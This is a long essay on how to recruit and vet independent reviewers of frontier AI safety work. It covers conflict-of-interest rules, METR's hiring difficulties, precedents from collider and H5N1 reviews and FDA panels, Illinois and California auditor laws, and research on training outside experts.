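I know of no good public figure for how many outside experts hold shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues say only that many do. Organisers also have to decide which holdings count as a conflict of interest. Most people with a pension own a little of Microsoft or Nvidia through an investment fund, and excluding them would leave almost no reviewers for very little benefit. A large direct holding should count even if the owner has promised it to charity, because she may still want the charity to get as much as possible.

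Some employees with equity argue that their friends and colleagues influence them more than their shares do. That may be true, but it is a reason to worry about friendships as well as shares, and shares are much easier to give up.

Donated computing power is harder to classify. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units by which AI companies measure and bill usage of their models. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not conducting a specific evaluation.

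METR's entire staff would fail the funnel's requirement on grants and computing power if it were read strictly. That reading seems too strict, because nobody can test a model without access to it. A review body could allow the access a review requires but treat free access for other research as a gift, since the company could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes was once open to money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

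People also move between the two sides. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and METR has listed frontier lab experience as a bonus in a job advertisement. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions left for industry. A reviewer who expects to make that move may be reviewing a future employer.

In 2025, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak worked for evaluators, Balesni at the nonprofit Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026. According to CNBC (2026), they believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, a reviewer with friends at a developer may now worry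 that her questions could put their jobs at risk.

### What the labour market shows

The report that METR could not fill jobs paying around $500,000 comes from a Business Insider interview with Barnes in the summer of 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she said the problem was talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In the same interview, which 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarised in Chinese, she said that METR would ideally be many times larger.

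That salary is the top of a range. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertised in March, offered between $285,548 and $503,116. An older advertisement for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000. The top of the newer range is 38% higher, although the two jobs may not be equivalent.

METR (2026) describes its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding equity. But equity can be a large part of a frontier developer's pay package, and a review body can't match that by offering shares in a developer without creating the stake it is trying to avoid.

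METR's income supports Barnes's claim that money is not the main obstacle. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative. That was more than METR's total contributions in 2024, which were $13.6 million according to the tax filing CNBC cites. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 total, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. Even so, $71 million would pay 35 people the top advertised salary for about four years, before any other costs.

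Others think money is still the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Both he and Barnes could be right, since METR is unusually well known and donors may be less generous to a smaller evaluator.

The shortage could soon get worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits of AI companies' compliance and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin also reports that METR assigned six employees to work as embedded evaluators. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees, so this one project took more than a tenth of them. Five such projects would require all 30 people in the illustrative funnel.

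Some evaluators have grown more easily. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. But its benchmarks measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries, and people who can build such benchmarks may not be able to judge a developer's safety argument.

The shortage may also be less severe for a part-time panel than METR's difficulties suggest. METR strongly prefers technical staff who can work in person in Berkeley, California. A professor who would not move there might still review research for a few weeks a year.

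### Professional stakes and the collider reviews

A reviewer can meet every financial requirement and still badly want the research to go ahead. Particle physics offers the clearest example. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

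Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. Wit Busza led one of the collider's experiments and Jack Sandweiss worked on another. Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek were theorists, and Jaffe had done early work on the kind of matter that strangelets would contain. All four were well qualified and belonged to the field that the collider was meant to advance.

They concluded that existing evidence and theory firmly ruled out a catastrophe. Much of their case rested on cosmic rays, natural particles that have struck the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist in its present form.

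CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same question about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its 2008 safety group had five theorists, four from CERN's own staff and one from an institute in Moscow. They too found no danger, and a committee of scientists from outside CERN's staff endorsed their report.

A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, but one made in the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also in the safety group, therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Those stars have survived too long for such black holes to be dangerous.

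Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the RHIC studies treated small probabilities. His *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) examined a separate paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, whose main bound on the risk was one in 50 million. With a world population of six billion, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. These were upper limits from one line of evidence, and the true risk might have been far lower or zero. But Kent was right that a tiny probability isn't automatically acceptable, and knowledge of particle physics doesn't qualify anyone to decide what risk is acceptable for everyone else.

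In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued that the physicists reviewing the collider were poorly placed to assess it neutrally because they had a professional interest in it. He proposed a federal board to review research that might threaten human survival. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor, considered how a court should handle a request to stop the LHC. He thought that judges who could not assess the physics could still look at who employed the reviewers and whether a close-knit profession might have persuaded itself that the collider was safe.

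The physicists had a good reply, which was that anyone competent could check their published arguments. The age of a white dwarf, for example, doesn't depend on who employs Mangano. Posner and Johnson had shown that the reviewers might be biased, but they had not found an error caused by that bias.

The reply has limits, though, because most people competent to check the arguments were also particle physicists, who shared the reviewers' interest in seeing the machine run. Kent came from a different area of physics, and his main criticism was about how much risk to accept. Both colliders have since run without disaster, but we can't infer from that whether the risk was one in 50 million or zero.

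AI reviewers can only partly make the same reply. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders have to take more of the review on trust, so the reviewers' stakes matter more than they did in physics. A review body can reduce the problem by publishing as much of its reasoning as it can and letting a second group with access check the rest.

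### Reviewers whose careers depend on danger

Some AI reviewers have the opposite professional stake. METR's stated mission is to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI. According to Business Standard, its president, Chris Painter, has called it "humanity's preparedness team". If AI turned out to be fairly safe, donors would have less reason to fund METR, and its researchers less reason to work there. Barnes has also argued that a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into governance and evaluation, which would benefit organisations like hers.

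This means that METR's independence from developers is not enough to make it neutral, just as CERN's nonprofit status did not make its physicists neutral about the LHC. It does not show that METR exaggerates. In 2025 METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, a result that did not suggest runaway progress.

The interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) point to bias in both directions. Several participants doubted the rigour and neutrality of research by AI companies. One thought AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they believed much of the good work had come from elsewhere. A panel that safety researchers choose by reputation could miss the academics most likely to disagree with them. The interviews can't show how common this prejudice is.

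Requiring reviewers to have no professional stake would exclude almost everyone qualified, because people rarely become expert in something they don't care about. The alternative is to balance the stakes, for example by including both someone who has publicly doubted the danger under review and someone who has publicly warned of it. Before seeing the evidence, each could write down which results would change their mind. If neither can think of any, the organisers should probably look for someone else.

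Equal numbers of reviewers on each side won't guarantee a good decision, since one side may be right. A false alarm delays useful research, but a missed danger could be much worse. The review body should account for that difference openly when it decides how much evidence it needs, rather than by filling the panel with pessimists.

### Enlarging the pool

Neighbouring sciences are the largest source of new reviewers. Suppose a programme trained 200 statisticians, security engineers and nuclear safety specialists to the necessary level. If 90% worked outside the developers, 90% of those had no shares in the developers or recent pay from them, 80% of those had no grants or computing power from them, and a quarter of those were available, the pool would gain about 32 people, more than doubling the original 30. Training them would take time, but Kent's criticism of the collider studies suggests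 that they could contribute sooner on questions such as how to express a risk and what level to accept.

Former and retired staff know the most about how developers work, but there are few of them. Of the 600 insiders in the funnel, perhaps 30 leave in a year. If half of them sell all their shares and half of those agree to serve, the panel gains seven or eight people. It must also wait until their pay from the company is no longer recent, and they will still have friends there. Many of them would be better suited to giving evidence to the panel than to being voting members.

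Foreign experts have less reason to favour a domestic company, though their own government may have an interest in the result. A developer may also refuse to show them sensitive material, so they are most useful where the evidence is public. Coming from another country does little to reduce a professional stake. The Moscow physicist in CERN's safety group worked in the same field as his colleagues and had the same reasons to want the LHC to run.

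Dedicated salaries would make more of the existing experts available. If paid leave from a university raised the share of experts available in the funnel from 25% to 50%, the pool would double to 60 without anyone learning a new field. METR's experience shows that high pay does not guarantee enough recruits, but a review body can offer part-time terms that let people keep their academic posts. The money should come from a funder with no interest in the findings, or the salary itself will give reviewers a stake.

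Paid leave is probably the best place to start, because it uses people who are already qualified. Training people from neighbouring sciences should begin at the same time, since it will take longer. If there are still too few reviewers, the organisers should relax a requirement openly rather than classify people with ties as independent. Dropping the rule on grants and computing power would increase the illustrative pool from 30 to 60, but half of those reviewers would have ties that the body must manage.

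## Writing conflict-of-interest rules

Some conflict-of-interest rules only require reviewers to fill in a form, while others keep them off the panel. Stricter rules generally remove more bias but also more expertise, and people find ways around all of them. A review body will usually need several rules, with the strictest for voting members.

A conflict-of-interest policy first has to define what counts as an interest. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of conflict rules in medicine, two US research funders set the threshold for disclosure at $10,000 in annual income or 5% of a company's equity. A percentage threshold works badly for frontier developers. Someone with 1% of a $100 billion company would own $1 billion in shares and still fall below the 5% threshold, so a fixed sum is better.

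The definition should also cover a partner's shares and benefits other than cash. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR may well have needed the credits, but a form that covered only income would have missed them.

### Disclosure

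Disclosure stops reviewers from hiding their ties and lets the body choose a stronger measure where it needs one. The body loses little expertise by requiring it, although some people will refuse to publish their finances. Reviewers can evade it most easily by being vague, for example by declaring "consulting for technology companies", so forms should ask for names, amounts and dates. The body should also check the answers before it publishes them, as the EU's scientific panel must do with its members' declarations.

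Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested figures to them. Advisers who were paid more when the student guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the student guessed high suggested about $20 if the student didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the student did. Students who knew about the incentive discounted the advice somewhat, but by less than the advisers had inflated it.

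The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate either because they feel a warning entitles them to or because they want to offset the scepticism they expect.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that advisers were about as likely to deceive with disclosure as without it. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and they were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it.

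Laboratory games played for small sums are not much like a panel whose members argue face to face and publish their reasons, but a review body still shouldn't assume that readers will correct for a disclosed interest. Disclosure may do the most good in advance, by leading an expert to turn down a consulting fee she would have to declare.

### Recusal and limits on conflicted members

Recusal prevents a member from deciding a case that affects her own income. It also deprives the panel of her knowledge, and she may know more about the company than any other member. She can still influence the decision by lobbying colleagues beforehand or staying for the discussion, so she should leave before it starts and not receive the papers.

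The rule should cover professional stakes too. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* notes that experts can advance their careers by citing their own research in the medical guidelines they write. Similarly, an AI reviewer whose own test provides the main evidence that a model is safe should not vote on whether that evidence is good enough.

Some of the best evidence on conflicted panels comes from the outside expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) draws on the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants declared one, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside.

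They then examined the votes at the 76 meetings that considered particular drugs and found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting. In one test, members with a tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Removing the conflicted voters would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have reversed the result of any.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, had a much larger sample of 1,379 members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. In her statistical model, members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. That would turn an even chance of a favourable vote into about 60%. The effect was strongest among members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.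 They had nearly five times the odds, which would turn an even chance into about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

Neither study was an experiment, so the ties may not have caused the votes. A company may hire experts who already like its drugs. Both studies also relied on the interests that members declared. The FDA could keep people with the most serious conflicts out of a meeting, so the results don't show how those people would have voted.

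These votes matter because the FDA usually follows them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency acted in line with its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

Given Pham-Kanter's results, it makes some sense for an AI review body to prefer experts with ties to several developers when the developers' interests conflict, for example when a panel compares two companies' safeguards. But when a panel must decide whether a kind of training is too dangerous, every developer may gain from a lenient answer, and ties to all of them could push a reviewer toward leniency.

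A limit on the share of conflicted members stops them from outvoting everyone else. Under the US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for clinical guidelines, conflicted members should be a minority and none should chair the group. For example, suppose an 11-member panel decides by simple majority and each member is equally likely to vote either way, so the chance of approval is 50%. If three members have ties that raise their chance of voting yes to 60%, the chance of approval rises to 57%. With six such members, it rises to 65%.

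This assumes that members vote independently, but in practice they try to persuade each other, so one conflicted expert can affect more than one vote. A limit on conflicted members still preserves more expertise than a ban. Organisers can evade the limit by counting only the largest ties as conflicts, or by asking a conflicted member to draft the report.

### Waivers, bars, divestment and cooling-off periods

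A waiver lets a panel keep an expert it can't replace when a stricter rule would exclude them. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA at the time would grant a waiver if the interest was too small to be likely to affect the expert's integrity, or if the agency's need for the expert outweighed the conflict. A cautious body would require both.

The drawback of a waiver is that it lets a potentially biased person take part. Organisers can also grant so many waivers that the rule stops mattering, and the same review found that the FDA issued them regularly. An AI review body should therefore name the unconflicted experts it approached first, at least in its own records, and publish the reason for each waiver. The person who recruited an expert should not grant that expert's waiver.

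The Association of American Medical Colleges used a similar rule, which it called a "rebuttable presumption". Lead researchers on clinical trials could not have financial relationships with the trial's commercial sponsor unless the benefits of the research outweighed the risks of the conflict. Under this rule, the researcher has to argue for an exception, so her colleagues don't have to argue against her, as they would if ties were permitted unless someone objected.

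An outright bar, which keeps anyone with a specified interest off the panel, is simpler. Anthropic's selection criteria include a narrow bar on holding equity in the company under review. A broad bar can halve the pool of reviewers. Companies can get round a bar by paying a university, a foundation or a relative, and organisers can get round it by calling a barred expert an adviser. The bar should therefore cover indirect payments and apply to everyone who helps to write the findings, whatever their title.

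Divestment lets an expert join a review after selling her shares, so the review gets her knowledge without her financial stake. But she may face a tax bill, give up a large future gain or be unable to sell private shares in time. She could also get around the requirement by giving the shares to her brother or buying them back after the report. A good rule would require the sale before she sees any confidential material and forbid a repurchase for at least a year after her term. A trust is a poor substitute if the trustee can't sell the shares either, because she still knows what she owns.

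Cooling-off periods require time to pass between working for a company and reviewing it. A period before the review stops people from judging their own recent work, and one afterwards makes it harder for reviewers to use the panel to get a job at the company. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so someone who has waited two years may no longer know how the company works. A company can also promise a job informally, or hire the reviewer as a consultant until the period ends. The rule should cover consulting, and the review body may have to pay people for the work they give up.

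### Conflicted witnesses

Conflict-of-interest rules for panel members don't cover the people who brief them. In late 2011, a US government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The board recommended that journals leave out the details in case someone misused them.

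The researchers revised their papers, and the government reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) explained that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. It also cited new evidence that knowing about particular mutations might improve surveillance of the virus.

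Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. In a leaked letter to the NIH, he complained that officials had designed the agenda and speaker list "to produce the outcome that occurred". He said the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research, so the board's decision would affect them. He also said that nobody from front-line surveillance was there to test the claim that publication would help, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He did not suggest a sinister motive, and he told Maher that he supported this kind of research (*Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*).

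Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, rejected the charge in a reply summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion, and that Osterholm had received a draft eight days before the meeting without commenting on it. She added that the government had chosen the board's expert members for their impartiality, and that an agriculture official and a senior World Health Organization official had represented surveillance. She also said the NIH had received no suggestions from Osterholm of other experts to invite, but he said he had recommended several.

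(CIDRAP News has a conflict of its own here, because Osterholm ran the centre that publishes it. It declared this in both articles.)

Patterson had good answers on surveillance and the draft agenda. But when members can't answer a technical question themselves, their impartiality doesn't make up for witnesses who have a stake in the answer. The NIH had a stake too. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (Collins, 2012) described the papers as reporting NIH-funded research, and NIH staff had organised the meeting.

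The board had originally wanted approved experts to see the full details, but officials decided this was too difficult to arrange. Maher reports that members therefore had to choose between full publication and none. Three members would have had to change sides to tie the vote on Fouchier's paper, and nobody can know whether different witnesses would have persuaded them.

An AI review body can avoid much of this by asking witnesses to complete the same declarations as members. It can't exclude every interested witness, since a developer's staff will have to explain their work. But the members should choose at least some witnesses themselves, including someone who understands the evidence and has nothing to gain from the decision.

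### Auditor independence in California and Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California followed in September with two laws on who may carry out AI audits, though neither requires developers to have one. The texts are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

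| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yearly audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 | Auditors who check AI controls needed to comply with state law; they must register from 2029 | Auditors who want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Auditor must identify and manage conflicts |
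| Fees | Allowed, but not dependent on the result | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates, not dependent on the result |
| Former employees | No waiting period in the audit rules | 12-month wait for staff who had a material role in the subject of the audit | No set waiting period |
| Future jobs | No restriction in the audit rules | No seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit | No set restriction |
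| Reviewing one's own work | No specific ban in the audit rules | Banned | No specific ban |

The Illinois rule on financial interests looks the strictest, but the law doesn't define "financial interest." The rule applies to the "third party" that the developer hires, which will usually be a firm, and it is unclear whether a firm has a financial interest when one of its employees owns shares in the developer. The audit report must list the conflicts of everyone who worked on it, which suggests that the law allows some conflicts.

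AB 1405 deals with individuals more carefully, but it became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, banned auditors from having any financial interest in the company apart from their pay. The final law bans only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but under the final version they could take one within days.

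Licensed accountants and their firms automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, which saves them from following two overlapping sets of rules. But the paragraph they are exempt from also gives the state agency its power to add independence standards, so accountants could apparently ignore any new standard written specifically for AI.

SB 813 leaves most of the detail to the agency, which has until January 2028 to write criteria. Auditors must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company they assess, and must report every year any changes in their funding that affect their independence. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so it will need conflict rules for its own advisers.

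All three laws let the company under audit pay the auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the following year. Illinois at least requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so outsiders can see which conflicts the auditor declared.

### Three candidates

Suppose a standing panel of nine is about to review a safety case from Alder, a fictional frontier AI developer. Six members without conflicts of interest have joined, and there are three candidates for the remaining seats.

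The first is a professor with a $300,000 research grant from Birch, Alder's main rival. The second left Alder eight months ago, after helping to design the safeguards under review. She still holds $2 million in Alder shares, which she can't sell until the company next arranges a sale. The third is a critic of Alder whose salary comes from an advocacy group that campaigns for a pause in frontier training.

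The strict rule excludes anyone who has received money or shares from any frontier developer in the past two years, or whose employer campaigns on the question under review. It allows no waivers. The lenient rule admits anyone who publicly discloses her interests, as long as she leaves the room for decisions about a company that pays her or whose shares she owns. It limits conflicted members to a third of the panel.

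| Candidate | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professor with a Birch grant | Excluded until two years after the last payment | Votes on Alder, but not on Birch |
| Former Alder employee | Excluded until two years after she sells her shares | Votes on Birch, but not on Alder |
| Critic from the advocacy group | Excluded while she works there | Votes on both |

The strict rule leaves three seats empty. The lenient rule fills them, but it lets the former employee review Birch, her old company's main rival, and a harsh review could raise the value of her shares.

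The professor has a weaker version of the same conflict. Her grant comes from Birch, which might benefit if the panel delayed Alder, but the grant probably doesn't depend on that. If the panel can't find anyone equally qualified without company money, it should let her vote on Alder with a published waiver. She should leave the meeting when the panel makes decisions about Birch. On general questions that affect both companies, such as how much testing a new model needs, she could speak but not vote.

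The former employee should be a witness. She knows how Alder's safeguards work and where they might fail, and the panel can question her without giving her a vote. The panel should publish her interests and ask her to leave before it deliberates. If she sells her shares, she could apply for a voting seat two years after leaving Alder, but she still shouldn't vote on safeguards she designed.

The critic is the hardest to classify, because her salary may depend on her reaching a particular conclusion. The panel should ask the group to promise in writing that it won't instruct her or punish her for her findings. It should also ask who funds the group. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of patient and consumer representatives than to those of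 its scientific members, even though drug companies finance some of the advocacy groups involved.

If the group gives that promise and has no large donor with a stake in a developer, the critic should have a vote. The panel would have to treat an employee of a pro-industry group the same way. With the professor and the critic, the panel would have two conflicted voting members, and it could fill the last seat with a statistician with no industry ties, even if she needs some training first.

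## Training outsiders to review AI research

The statistician in the last seat on the Alder panel can analyse an experiment but has never worked on a frontier model. How long she needs to train depends on what the panel will ask her to do. She must be able to follow the argument of a safety case and see where it might fail. She may have to spot a flawed experiment, such as one with no control condition, or notice that the company has left out an earlier run with a worse result. The panel might also want her to test the model herself.

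An able scientist can probably learn to follow the argument and spot the more common flaws in about three months of full-time work. Learning to notice omissions may take years, and designing new tests requires specialists. These are rough estimates, and much of the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

### Learning a field by talking

The theory of interactional expertise comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a group's language and practices develop together, but that an individual can learn the language without taking part in the practices. For example, the language of tennis wouldn't exist if nobody played, but someone who has never held a racket can come to understand the game by talking to players for long enough.

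Collins's 2004 paper, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places this ability between formal knowledge and physical skill. Doing the work itself requires what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, which nobody can get from conversation alone. The theory therefore suggests that a reviewer might learn to judge tests of AI models through conversation, but is much less likely to learn to run them that way.

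Collins and Evans also proposed a bolder version, the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that in principle no language-only test could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. They accept that it may be wrong and that it is hard to check, because a person might fail such a test after too little conversation or pass it by having learned in other ways as well.

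### The gravitational-wave tests

Collins tried the theory on himself. He has no physics degree, but he began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he says he still couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

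For the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email. Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers without names attached, knowing that Collins had written one set. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

Collins's result was impressive, but it is limited evidence that outsiders can review research. The test compared him with only one physicist, so a poor performance by the physicist would have made Collins look better. The judges saw only written answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Answering questions is also different from finding a fault in a document that a company has written to persuade its readers.

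Collins's ten years of close contact probably overstate how long a reviewer needs, because he was doing sociology rather than taking a course. By the late 1990s he was joining in the physicists' technical conversations. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins claimed that work on a 40-metre prototype hadn't taught the team enough about noise to build 4-kilometre detectors with confidence. AI reviewers will often have to judge whether a small test justifies a large decision, and they too may get their best objections from insiders.

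By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded, so he arranged a second test with eight new questions. One asked what sources of noise a detector would avoid by being underground and very cold. Nine people answered. The markers saw the answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total was 32. The table gives the results from three of the groups of markers.

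| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists new to the subject | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as the physicists in the field and well above the scientists down the corridor. The best of those scientists had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers they read for peer review and policy committees. A busy professor might come to an AI panel with much the same preparation. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a good scientist from a neighbouring field still needs training.

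The social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone similar marks. An organiser without specialist knowledge would probably be no better at judging whether a reviewer is ready.

Marking answers is closer to a reviewer's job than writing them, and Collins's marking showed that his expertise had slipped. He gave the physicists four points fewer than their colleagues did. He thought they were wrong about the underground detector because he believed, as specialists had a decade earlier, that the main reason to go underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. Specialists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A reviewer with out-of-date knowledge of AI could likewise judge sound work to be wrong.

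Collins thought a short conversation could repair most gaps of this kind, but getting to know the people again would take years. When he looked through the emails he had saved from the first two days after physicists detected a gravitational wave, he knew only about 20 of the 45 senders and often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message.

This kind of knowledge can't be found in papers. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper whose result looked respectable and important. His colleagues had stopped believing his claims by then, and when Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it. A newcomer to AI could easily waste weeks on a similar paper. But a reviewer who learns whom the specialists ignore may also pick up their prejudices. Collins writes that he came to like the physicists and their project, so years of immersion can give an outsider a professional stake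 of her own.

### Later games and the critics

Collins and Evans later used imitation games with other groups. In each game, a judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who is pretending to. Blind people did much better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind. Collins thinks this is because blind people live among sighted people and hear them talk all the time, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss their lives. Collins and Evans had expected these games to reveal the limit of their strong hypothesis, and were surprised when they didn't. They now think the hypothesis needs to be modified, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

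The games support the general theory but provide little evidence about how long it would take to train a reviewer, because blind people have talked with sighted people all their lives and a new panel member might get three months with AI researchers.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Lima argued that deep understanding must rest on practice. They distinguished learning through talk alone, learning near the work and learning by doing it, and claimed that each kind limits what the learner can understand. In *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans replied that all three could in principle lead to the same fluency, though seeing the work would speed up the learning. They also called Ribeiro and Lima's evidence thin, since trainees could be expected to find a visit to their future workplace helpful.

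A review body doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides expect contact with the work to help. *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (Ribeiro, 2013) offered its framework as a way to design better training. A course for AI reviewers should therefore include some practice, even for people who will never run a test for a panel.

Ribeiro and Lima also pointed out, and Collins and Evans agree, that the result of a game depends on the judge. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly expect them to read traffic lights by position, so they can catch a pretender by asking about it. The examiners of new reviewers should likewise know which mistakes beginners tend to make.

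In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix worried that Collins had put activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. A panel could misuse the idea of interactional expertise by appointing someone who talks fluently about AI at conferences. Collins and Evans themselves object to using the term to admit people to technical debates without separate evidence that they have the expertise.

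### Can training help people find mistakes?

Medical journals have tested whether training helps reviewers find errors, but there are no comparable trials for reviewers of AI research. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. Before the training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a paper.

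Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found slightly more errors than untrained reviewers, on average 3.25 out of nine compared with 2.7. It rates this evidence as low certainty. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group concerned with scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

These people were already reviewing for a leading medical journal, and they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. The training packages were short, so a longer course with more practice might do better, but it would be unwise to assume a large improvement.

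Adding reviewers may help more than training the ones a panel already has. By Cochrane's figures, an untrained reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error and a trained one has a 36% chance. If two untrained reviewers read the paper separately, the chance that at least one finds the error is 51%, and with five it is 83%. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Panel members should still write down the problems they find before discussing them, so that their reviews stay separate.

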